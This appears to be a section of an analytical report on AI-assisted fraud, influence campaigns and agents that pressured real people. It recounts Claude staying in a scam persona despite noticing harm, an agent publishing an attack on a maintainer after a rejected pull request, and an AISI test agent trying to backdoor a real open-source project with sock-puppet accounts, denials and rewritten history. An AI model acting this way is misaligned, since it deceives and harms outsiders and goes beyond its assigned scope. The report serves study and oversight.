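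The studio also had an easier way to collect money than the Elena fraudster, who had forty bank accounts. Its users got a limited number of messages and matches and paid for more, so the studio could profit from the conversations themselves without asking anyone for a loan. It needed to stay in the app stores, so it hid features from their reviewers. Anthropic doesn't say how much users spent, so we can't tell how many of the 25,000 people the studio reached lost money.

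Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. The system prompt looked like one for an ordinary companion or role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the business behind it. In a few cases Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, but carried on as the persona. Heiding and colleagues found the same difficulty with phishing emails.

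Anthropic says the misuse cases as a whole involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but doesn't specify which of them ran the dating personas. It found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities. This could be due to better safeguards, restricted access, higher prices or misuse that the company missed.

### OpenAI's and Google's cases

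OpenAI's recent cases involve more people. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam OpenAI calls "Date Bait", which targeted Indonesian men with advertisements for a dating and escort service. An automated chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, where scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing them to pay larger and larger sums for invented tasks and fees.

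In another operation, "False Witness", scammers posed as lawyers and American officials who could recover money people had already lost to fraud. They used ChatGPT mainly to translate messages, and also to make fake bar association cards. The network WhatsApp had flagged ran several kinds of scam at once, including one in which fake police officers demanded fines for serious crimes.

| Case | Reported by | People reached | Evidence of losses |
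|---|---|---|---|
| Romance-scam bot | Anthropic, 2025 | Unknown | None given |
| Dating apps | Anthropic, 2026 | At least 25,000 in two weeks | None given |
| Date Bait | OpenAI, 2026 | Perhaps hundreds at a time | Scammers' messages suggest thousands of dollars a day |
| False Witness | OpenAI, 2026 | Unknown | Scammers' messages suggest thousands of dollars from individual victims |
| Network flagged by WhatsApp | OpenAI, 2026 | Perhaps hundreds | Scammers' messages mention victims losing thousands of dollars |

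OpenAI stresses that it couldn't verify the scammers' claims. Workers may exaggerate their takings to please a supervisor, and a scammer's message to a colleague doesn't prove that a payment was made. The account of False Witness has some outside support, because the FBI and at least one of the law firms the scammers impersonated had issued public warnings about the scheme.

The OpenAI report also attributes much of Date Bait's success in attracting people to its targeted advertising rather than its AI-written text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had found that criminals were generally adding AI to operations they already ran. The dating-app studio went further and designed its product around automated conversation.

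Forced labour persists in these scams despite automation. In the network that WhatsApp flagged, OpenAI found records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and references to apparent detention and escape attempts. Some of the people typing the prompts may therefore have been victims of trafficking.

Google's evidence comes partly from Mandiant, its business that investigates computer break-ins, so it includes some cases seen from the victim's side. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were becoming more productive at researching targets, writing malware and social engineering (tricking people into giving them access). By May, the group was describing a move towards "industrial-scale" use of generative models. These findings describe how attackers work but don't measure how many more people they deceived.

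### Posing as an employee

Anthropic found North Koreans using Claude to obtain and keep remote programming jobs at foreign companies under false identities, in breach of international sanctions. Unlike most impersonators, they had to do a job as well as keep up the deception. Claude helped them invent careers, write applications, prepare for interviews and answer colleagues.

About 90% of the activity Anthropic analysed was programming, and the other 10% was interview preparation. The company estimates that about 80% of the use was consistent with someone who already had a job. Once hired, the workers kept up the deception largely by delivering code that satisfied their employers, an ability the Turing-test games didn't test.

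Anthropic believes that the workers could not code or communicate professionally without AI. Its simulated examples include someone asking what a smiling emoticon means. But the company cannot see what people can do without Claude, and competent programmers also use it all day. The evidence of dependence is strongest where workers asked about very basic matters.

Anthropic cites an FBI estimate that these schemes earn North Korea hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That figure does not measure what AI added, because the schemes existed before chatbots, when the government relied on people with years of technical training. If Anthropic is right about the workers' skills, the main change is that North Korea can now use people it would once have had to train.

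### Cloned voices, faces and images

Criminals have also imitated particular people with software that copies a voice or face. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of the finance chief and other colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of the original email but was reassured by the call. In 2025, someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, in messages to foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. American officials said those attempts failed.

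Ordinary families receive such calls too. AARP, an American organisation for older people, describes fraudsters cloning a voice to pretend that a relative is in trouble. Experiments had already found that listeners often mistake a clone for the real speaker. These cases also show that a fake can sometimes get people to send money, but not how often. They may not have involved a language model, because a person can write the script for a cloned voice.

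Blackmailers use fabricated images too. In 2023 the FBI warned that criminals were turning ordinary photographs from social media into sexual images and threatening to circulate them. A blackmailer who has a model that produces such images doesn't need genuine private material.

### What the official figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. Its 2025 figures were the first to count AI-related cases separately, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). IC3 received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million. The table compares these losses with figures from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) and an IC3 summary of it.

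| Type of complaint | Reported losses in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion |
| Business email compromise, such as a false payment request from an executive | $3.0 billion |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million |
| Government impersonation | $798 million |
| Extortion | $122 million |
| Any type marked as AI-related | $893 million |

The last row overlaps with the others because IC3 uses "AI-related" as a label for the tool, and this label can be added only after a type of crime is chosen. Investment fraud made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, or about 71%, according to SecureWorld's *FBI*. Older adults accounted for $352 million of those losses, according to AARP.

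AI-related complaints accounted for about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. These percentages are poor estimates of how much fraud involves AI because, as SecureWorld points out, they depend on victims recognising and reporting its use. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI also thinks its figures may be too low. Martin would probably report Elena for romance fraud without mentioning AI, because he couldn't tell from her letters that a model had written them. Someone else might blame AI for a fake video that a person had edited by hand.

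The dating apps show how large the gap could be. In two weeks, that one network talked to more people than filed AI-related complaints with the FBI in all of 2025. Many of the people it talked to may have lost nothing, or too little to report, but they had no easy way to find out that they had been talking to a model.

A few victims who try to complain may reach scammers instead. The OpenAI investigators found a website linked to False Witness that posed as IC3, and its complaint button led to a scammer's Telegram account. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that IC3 received more than 10,500 complaints about such recovery scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion. Nobody knows what share of these scams involved a model.

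Even a perfect total of losses from frauds involving AI would not show how much money people had lost because of AI. Suppose a gang steals $100 million with a model but would have stolen $80 million with human typists. The total would include the whole $100 million, although the model added only $20 million. If the gang would have stolen the same amount anyway and only saved on wages, the model would have added nothing to the victims' losses.

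HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* lists extortion among the three most frequently reported crimes, but it accounts for only $122 million, or about 0.6% of losses. That figure covers all reported extortion, with or without AI, so the part involving fabricated images must be smaller. Financial losses are also a poor measure of this crime, since a teenager threatened with a fake sexual image may suffer badly and pay nothing. The FBI counts ransomware and data breaches separately, so a threat to leak a company's files might be recorded under another category.

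### Which cases are missing

Anthropic says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The dating-app network is in the report partly because it was so large. It is therefore a poor example of an average scam, and multiplying its size by the number of scam groups would not give a reliable total.

Each developer also sees only what happens on its own service. The dating-app studio used models from several companies, so no single developer could see the whole operation. If criminals run a downloadable model on their own computers, no AI company can see what they do with it. Criminals may also switch to another model after a company closes their accounts.

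Failed attempts are also missing from the reports, because a fraudster who connects a model to a dating site, gets no replies and gives up is unlikely to interest an investigator. The reports don't include a full count of the people who ignored a message either. Without those numbers, we can't calculate how often a scam conversation or a ransom demand succeeds, which researchers can do in an experiment.

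The companies have mixed incentives to publish, because a report on a large criminal operation makes their investigators look capable and their models powerful, but also reveals that their safeguards failed. Outside leads and public warnings support parts of some accounts, though few outsiders can see the conversations. A rise in reported cases could mean that criminals are using models more, that the companies have become better at finding them, or that the companies have decided to publish more.

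## Influence campaigns: their reach and cost

A political influence campaign needs an audience, but not the bank accounts that limited the Elena fraudster, because its targets only have to change an opinion or a vote. The organisers of a covert campaign also hide who they are or who is paying them. Governments and private firms ran such campaigns long before chatbots existed, so the important question is whether a model helps them persuade more people or only write more text.

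### What the models do

Anthropic traced one network to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The operators used Claude to write political articles, and to rewrite real journalists' work with a slant, for about 70 invented news sites. They published the articles under the names of invented reporters. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles and spread them. Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The slant varied with the audience and apparently with the customer, and the operators sometimes rewrote one story in opposite political directions.

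Models also make it easier to work in a foreign language. Chinese firms that sell online propaganda have few staff with the necessary skills, and *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) suggests that models may ease this shortage. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who gave ChatGPT instructions in Russian, asked mostly for posts in English, and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian.

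Most of these campaigns used models to publish rather than to converse. One exception was linked by Anthropic to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group in exile. The operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then discuss politics with his contacts in his name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that an AI was involved. In the experiment described earlier, a model similarly imitated a researcher to his friends, but here the operators gave the contacts no explanation afterwards.

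A campaign with hundreds of accounts also needs to decide which account posts what, and where. Chinese firms sell software for this. Ohlberg describes one product, Army Dog, which managers use to assign tasks to commenters, hand out talking points, and set the time and place of each comment. People still do much of the work. A Turkish company used Claude to build a more automated platform aimed at Malaysian voters, with about 1,000 fake X accounts. Its operators could set how many artificial views each politician got, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views for the prime minister. In the cases that Anthropic and OpenAI describe, people usually made such choices themselves or wrote the rules for them in advance.

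### How far the campaigns spread

Both companies rate campaigns on the six-category Breakout Scale from the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation. In Category One, the material stays within one community on one platform. In Category Two, it appears in several places but doesn't spread beyond the campaign's own accounts. In Category Three, it has reached several communities on several platforms, and in Category Four, mainstream media have carried it. The highest categories require much wider public attention or an effect on policy.

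The table includes two China-linked campaigns from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). In one, the operators posed as ordinary Americans worried that data centres were raising electricity bills.

| Campaign | Reported by | Known size | Known engagement | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts praising a Kenyan minister | Anthropic | Batches of 50 posts | No real people reached | One |
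| Posts on American data centres and tariffs | OpenAI | Not given | Little or none for most posts | One |
| LKM Company's news sites | Anthropic | About 70 sites and 320 X accounts | Little for most articles | Two |
| Malaysian election platform | Anthropic | About 1,000 X accounts | Millions, by the operators' own unverified count | Two |
| A Russian-run "think tank" | OpenAI | Posts on five platforms | Few views, but 10,000–20,000 followers on typical Telegram channels | Three, lower end |
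| Rybar, a Russian media network | OpenAI | 1.4 million subscribers on its main channel | From 57 to over 150,000 views for posts in one batch | Three, top end |
| Defence of an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | OpenAI | Six Facebook pages posing as news outlets | Usually fewer than ten reactions per post | Four, lower end |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Daily broadcasts | Audience size not given | Four |

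A higher category doesn't always mean a larger audience. The Argentine campaign reached Category Four because regional news sites published some of its articles, although almost nobody reacted to its Facebook posts. Rybar had far more readers but stayed in Category Three because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet repeating its material. The scale also leaves room for judgement. Anthropic placed a fake-news operation in Bangladesh in Category Three. Its videos appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic reported no evidence that they had reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them.

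The Rybar case allows an unusually direct comparison between the effect of a tweet's text and the effect of the account that posts it. One user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed from an account with 827. The larger account had roughly 700 times as many followers, and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. This wasn't a controlled experiment, since the texts differed, but the same model wrote both tweets, and the difference in followers is by far the most likely explanation for the difference in views.

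Posting in large volumes didn't make up for a lack of followers. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement recorded that their unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or about 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments. The same user had asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, and the unit apparently went ahead with other tools. OpenAI found YouTube videos from that campaign with at most four views each.

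Anthropic also found that most of the content it uncovered drew little or no genuine engagement. State media, which already had radio stations, television channels and readers, had the widest reach. But Anthropic sees campaigns while people are still preparing them, and it closed some before they could build an audience. Neither company's reports would include a campaign that succeeded without being noticed.

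Some harm doesn't need a large audience. The Chinese user described sending terrorist images to a dissident by private message, and faking another dissident's death with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone. OpenAI matched part of this account to real posts but could not confirm most of the claimed effects. A threat or insult that reaches only its target would score very low on the Breakout Scale. So would the impersonation of the Iranian activist, no matter how much information it drew from the activist's contacts.

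### What the GoLaxy documents show

The most ambitious plans come from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *The GoLaxy Documents* (Goldstein and Benson, 2025) released its leaked internal files through Vanderbilt University. *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (The New York Times, 2025) reports that the company claims to have a "Smart Propaganda System" that follows public debate, picks targets in real time, and quickly produces replies. The company also claims to have profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that another database covers Taiwanese politicians, including their careers, homes and religion, and that the aim was to tailor campaigns to divide Taiwanese society.

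GoLaxy's account of its own system is good evidence of what the company hoped to sell, but much weaker evidence of what the system did. The New York Times could not tell from the files whether GoLaxy had ever used the system to generate and distribute propaganda automatically. In December 2023, before Taiwan's election, the company recommended messages that would exploit divisions among voters, but that doesn't show anyone sent them. Former American officials said they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy campaigns in the United States.

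According to the files, GoLaxy ran two earlier campaigns. It used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's pandemic policies, apparently to little effect. It also identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts during the dispute over Hong Kong's 2020 security law and pushed messages that played down opposition to the law. Both campaigns concerned events that began well before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they provide little evidence of what current models add.

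GoLaxy denies building a bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections. After The New York Times contacted it, the company removed references to its national security work from its website. The removal makes the denial less credible, but it doesn't show that the system worked.

Goldstein and Benson consider this kind of propaganda already operational. In The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, they describe fake personas adaptable enough to be tailored to a single target. Ohlberg is more cautious, concluding that fully autonomous systems are still largely in testing. She cites researchers who found that the fake accounts named in the files were at an early stage of development, with no sign yet of a sophisticated campaign. Her reading fits the evidence better because it draws on what the accounts did as well as what GoLaxy promised.

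### Swarms and the limits of attention

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of something close to what GoLaxy advertises. They use "swarm" to mean a group of AI agents that work together on an influence campaign and imitate human social behavior. *Science* published a version of the paper in 2026.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on African politics, gives a stricter definition of an AI swarm. The agents must maintain identities or roles over time, share information, adjust to how people respond, and pursue a common aim with some autonomy. This excludes botnets that repeat fixed messages and human-led campaigns that use a model to write their posts.

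Most of the campaigns in the table were human-led in this sense. The operation linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization came closer to a swarm. Its members shared an AI agent that had long-term memory files and could keep producing content without someone directing each session, but a committee still approved material. Anthropic could not establish how much genuine engagement the accounts attracted. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* likewise concludes that, across the field, the components exist but nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

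Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and other sceptics doubt that more or better text from AI models would change much. They argue that the internet already holds more false and slanted material than anyone could read, and that what people see and believe depends mainly on where they direct their attention and whom they trust.

The sceptics have the stronger evidence on campaigns that broadcast. The Chinese unit's 50,000 posts and the six Rybar tweets show that output alone doesn't produce an audience. But a swarm could instead join conversations people were already having, as the Zurich bots did on Reddit. Randomised trials show that such conversations can change minds, and the dating apps showed that software can keep up conversations with tens of thousands of people. These results come from different settings, however, and nobody has shown a political campaign doing all of this together.

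Fake accounts might also help one another gain attention. If a hundred of them praise a post, the platform may show it to more people, and readers may think the opinion is common. The Malaysian platform's operators tried something similar with artificial views, but the only evidence that it worked comes from their own dashboards. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether coordinated accounts can earn real followers and trust before a platform removes them. An experiment could measure this by comparing coordinated accounts with the same number of independent ones, although researchers would need a way to run it without deceiving the public.

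### The cost of persuading a voter

Campaigns also have to pay to reach people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) divides persuasion into two steps, in which a voter receives the message and then accepts it. The paper estimates, from two survey experiments and simulations of real campaigning, that a chatbot costs $48–74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. Both figures include the cost of reaching voters.

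The main part of the calculation can be written as:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of one invitation ÷ (share who agree to talk × share of those whom the conversation persuades)

Suppose an online advertisement costs 30 cents per viewer, 10% of viewers start a conversation with a chatbot, and the chatbot persuades 5% of those who do. Each conversation then costs $3 and each persuaded voter costs $60. These figures are invented and leave out computing, which might add a few cents. If only 1% of viewers start a conversation, the cost per persuaded voter rises to $600, even though the chatbot is just as persuasive.

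The same reasoning applies to the published range. The table is based on the assumptions that nearly all the money is spent finding people willing to talk, and that those who still talk are as easy to persuade as before.

| Share who agree to talk, compared with the original estimate | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|
| As estimated | $48–74 |
| Three-quarters | $64–99 |
| Half | $96–148 |
| A quarter | $192–296 |
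| A tenth | $480–740 |

The chatbot's advantage over ordinary campaigning becomes uncertain if the share falls by half, and disappears well before the share falls to a quarter. Persuasion experiments can't measure this share because their participants had already agreed to take part. The researchers conclude that ordinary methods are much easier to expand. They thought chatbots probably did not pose a substantial persuasion threat to democratic societies in 2025, but expected the risk to grow as more people used them. A campaign could exploit this wider use only by influencing what popular chatbots tell their users or by getting people to use its own chatbot.

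A covert campaign has different costs. A fake account can reply to someone who is already arguing online, so it doesn't need to buy an advertisement or ask permission to start a conversation. But the accounts have to stay online, and the Chinese user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of those attacking Takaichi within days. Organisers may also want things a model can't provide. One Rybar user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for election interference, apparently in Africa, that included local agents and large events. The most ambitious of the user's African projects had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, though OpenAI found no sign of matching activity on the ground.

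### Whether labels help

Some policymakers want to require labels on AI-written text, hoping that readers will be more critical of it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested whether labels have this effect, using messages about public policy. Participants read a message labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a person, or with no label. The messages moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 94.6% of the participants who saw a label believed it, the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

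Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people rated the same arguments as less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI. In another, people were more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they did not know the source. The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Someone can dislike a message because an AI wrote it and still move towards its position. That doesn't explain the legal advice result, where people may have had a better reason to care who was responsible for the advice.

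The newer labelling result is consistent with the election experiments, in which voters knew they were talking to an AI and still changed their views. Labels would do even less against covert campaigns, because their organisers are unlikely to use them. In two of OpenAI's cases, operators removed long dashes from ChatGPT's text, apparently to make it look human. A label with only the words "AI-generated" also wouldn't disclose who paid for the message, which is what these organisers most want to hide.

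## Agents that pressured real people without being told to

In influence campaigns, people decide whom to mislead and use a model to help. In two cases from 2026, however, agents pressured real people, apparently without being asked to. One agent was assigned to fix bugs in scientific software, and the other was working on a hacking exercise.

Both cases involve open-source software, programs whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. Most of this work happens on the website GitHub. Someone who wants to change a program submits a pull request, and a maintainer, often a volunteer, either merges the change into the program or closes the request.

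### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun sent the project a pull request for a small speed improvement. The project had labelled the task a "good first issue", meaning one suitable for beginners (Willison, 2026). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had found the improvement himself and had spent longer describing it than he would have needed to write the code, so that a newcomer could learn by doing it. The project also required a human to take part in every new contribution, so he closed the request.

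The account belonged to an agent called MJ Rathbun. It replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* gives the post's title as "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Shambaugh says that the agent had researched him and that its posts contained obvious factual errors.

The agent's complaint was partly fair. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's objection that Shambaugh closed the request because it came from an AI, not because the code was bad. That was his reason at the time, although the maintainers later concluded that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile. A human contributor might have made the same complaint. But the agent left out why the project reserves such tasks for people, and it turned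 a dispute about a rule into an attack on a named volunteer's character.

The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online. The pull request, the attack and the apology all happened within 59 hours of continuous activity.

The attack didn't get the code merged, but it affected what other people thought of Shambaugh. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. This is only his impression, and people who comment aren't typical readers. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then published and later withdrew an article about the case that contained quotations an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. He also lost much of his privacy by speaking publicly about the attack, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*.

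### The operator's account

The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In the statement Shambaugh published, the operator describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it working on a computer. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The statement therefore doesn't show which model wrote the attack.

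The operator had told the agent to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog frequently about its work. Most of the operator's later messages were only a few words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator's statement includes the words "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests that the operator left out a "not". After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally. That message may have contributed to the apology, so the apology isn't good evidence that the agent corrected itself.

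OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file that both the operator and the agent can edit. MJ Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God", with instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down when it was right. The file also prohibited being an asshole or leaking private information, and described everything else as "fair game". It didn't mention revenge. The operator doesn't know when some of the most combative lines appeared, so the agent may have written them itself.

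Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person wrote it or prompted it by hand while pretending to be an autonomous agent. The agent wrote long posts faster than a person could have researched them, and its style differed from the operator's misspelled prose. But the operator is anonymous, has released no activity logs, and had a strong reason to play down their role. People also often posed as agents around OpenClaw. Shambaugh cites an early estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

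His odds are a careful personal judgement. The evidence about speed and style makes it very likely that a model wrote and uploaded the text. It is much weaker evidence on whether someone typed "write about this guy" beforehand, because a model would have worked just as fast after such an order. On that point, we mostly have to rely on the operator's own account.

If the operator is telling the truth, the agent acted unprompted, but the operator had made this more likely. The agent had orders to blog about its work and instructions in its personality file to push back, and no one was checking its posts, so it was likely to write something about a rejection. The dating company that told its agent to keep members whatever it took would bear a similar share of the blame.

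### Why it wasn't blackmail

Shambaugh presents the case as a warning about agents that carry out blackmail threats. But MJ Rathbun didn't blackmail him by the definition used for the simulated tests. It never offered to keep anything quiet in return for a merge. It published first, and the material wasn't secret.

The post was partly retaliation, since it followed the refusal and criticised Shambaugh for it. "Retaliation" here describes the order of events and doesn't imply that the program felt insulted. The post was also pressure, because the agent linked to it in the pull request's discussion when the maintainers could still have reopened the request. Shambaugh thinks the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code.

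The case shows that an AI agent can now carry out some of the steps towards blackmail outside a simulation. The agent picked out an individual, gathered material about him and published it under his name.

### A hacking exercise that reached real people

The second case is much better documented because the organisation running the agents kept full records. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one such challenge, across seven models and two ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

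The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes the most serious sequence. A Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a project whose name matched a keyword. That project led it to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the agent's network records. Neither developer had any connection to AISI, but the agent planned to hide malicious code in the software that one of them maintained, wrongly assuming that an update would carry the code into the simulated network.

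The agent submitted a pull request that combined a real bug fix with hidden malware, and spent about 34 hours trying to get the maintainer to accept it. It created a second GitHub account and posed as an independent user who had checked the code and found nothing wrong. It also wrote to both developers under invented names. It made five of its approaches through a file-transfer service, using two to send malicious files and three to try to persuade someone to merge the code.

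Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, publicly warned the maintainer that the request contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent denied it, rewrote the record of its earlier changes to make them look harmless, and used its second account to vouch for the code. According to a summary of the model's reasoning in AISI's technical paper, which Willison reproduces, the model planned to delay the second account's comment by a few minutes so that the support would look independent. The first account then thanked the second for its help. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent also replaced the malware with a new version while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake.

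The maintainer refused the request. AISI noticed the activity only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. It has found no resulting harm, although the agent briefly gained access to an isolated environment where a suspicious member of the public was testing the agent's code.

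The agent used impersonation and deception to try to influence one decision by one maintainer. AISI describes no threats by the agent, so this wasn't blackmail. In the technical paper, quoted in Socket's *UK Cyber Test*, AISI says it had never before seen such severe deception "targeted at a real person, unprompted, in the real world".

"Unprompted" needs qualifying here because AISI had asked the agent to carry out a cyberattack, though on a simulated network. The institute didn't tell the agent to deceive anyone, but didn't forbid it either, because it had assumed that models with safety training didn't need to be told. MJ Rathbun, by contrast, was doing a harmless job.

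### What the rates measure

AISI ran Mythos 5 in 43 of the 122 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 35, and the other five models in 44. Both of Sol's actions occurred in a single run, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine. Anthropic gives the same count, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
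| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 21% covers all kinds of out-of-scope actions by Mythos 5, including some that involved only computers, so it isn't the rate at which the model pressured people. In four runs, for example, agents connected their attack tools to the internet through public services, as Sol also did. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to one agent's sustained effort, which included the fake reviewers and the messages to developers. If that was the only run in which an agent pressured people, the rate was 1 in 43, or about 2%.

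The runs weren't independent either. One agent left messages on GitHub for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for using its accounts. Later agents found and used them. One bad run could make others worse, so the usual margins of error for 43 separate trials don't apply. The Hacker News points out that AISI hasn't shown that it tested Mythos 5 and Sol under matching conditions, so the table isn't enough to conclude that either model is safer.

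These figures are not estimates of how agents behave in public use. AISI had switched off the companies' safety classifiers for cyberattacks and left the internet open so that agents could download tools. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. That probably encouraged extreme methods, but agents also went beyond their limits in some runs where they had what they needed. An office assistant with its filters on would have fewer reasons and opportunities to do any of this, but it might have access to far more personal information.

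### Whether the agent knew the people were real

Mistaking a maintainer for a character in an exercise is a serious error, but a different one from knowingly deceiving a stranger. The original records contain evidence for both interpretations of Mythos 5's behavior. At one point it reasoned that GitHub was probably real, but it also called the developers "personas" and treated them as part of the test.

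In AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much this belief mattered. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its full history with a summary so that it can keep working. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or stopped it and asked about the maintainer.

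Once the researchers had added about four facts about the victim, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it was left to continue the task, it went ahead in every run, even with all 16 facts. Also adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was far more effective, though the model still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave bad reasons for saying no. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that it leaned towards whatever would let the model finish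 its task. Mythos 5 did this more than weaker Anthropic models did, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain it.

I would put less weight on the gap between what the model said and what it did.

Every replay started with the attack already prepared. A direct question may also draw attention to a harm that the model hadn't factored in as it worked. The people in the replays were simulated, so a model that detected this could have been more likely to carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it detected the simulation too often.

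All of the seven models in the replays except Claude Opus 5.5 went ahead with the attack at least once. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios, in which a model starts a hacking challenge with a summary of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rates for Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 were 1% or less. These are rates of attempted attacks on software, which didn't always involve pressuring a person.

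The low rates for the newest Claude models are encouraging but, like their low blackmail scores, hard to interpret, because these models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were being tested. GPT-5.5's clean record is also less reassuring than it looks, because when the model held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of its task.

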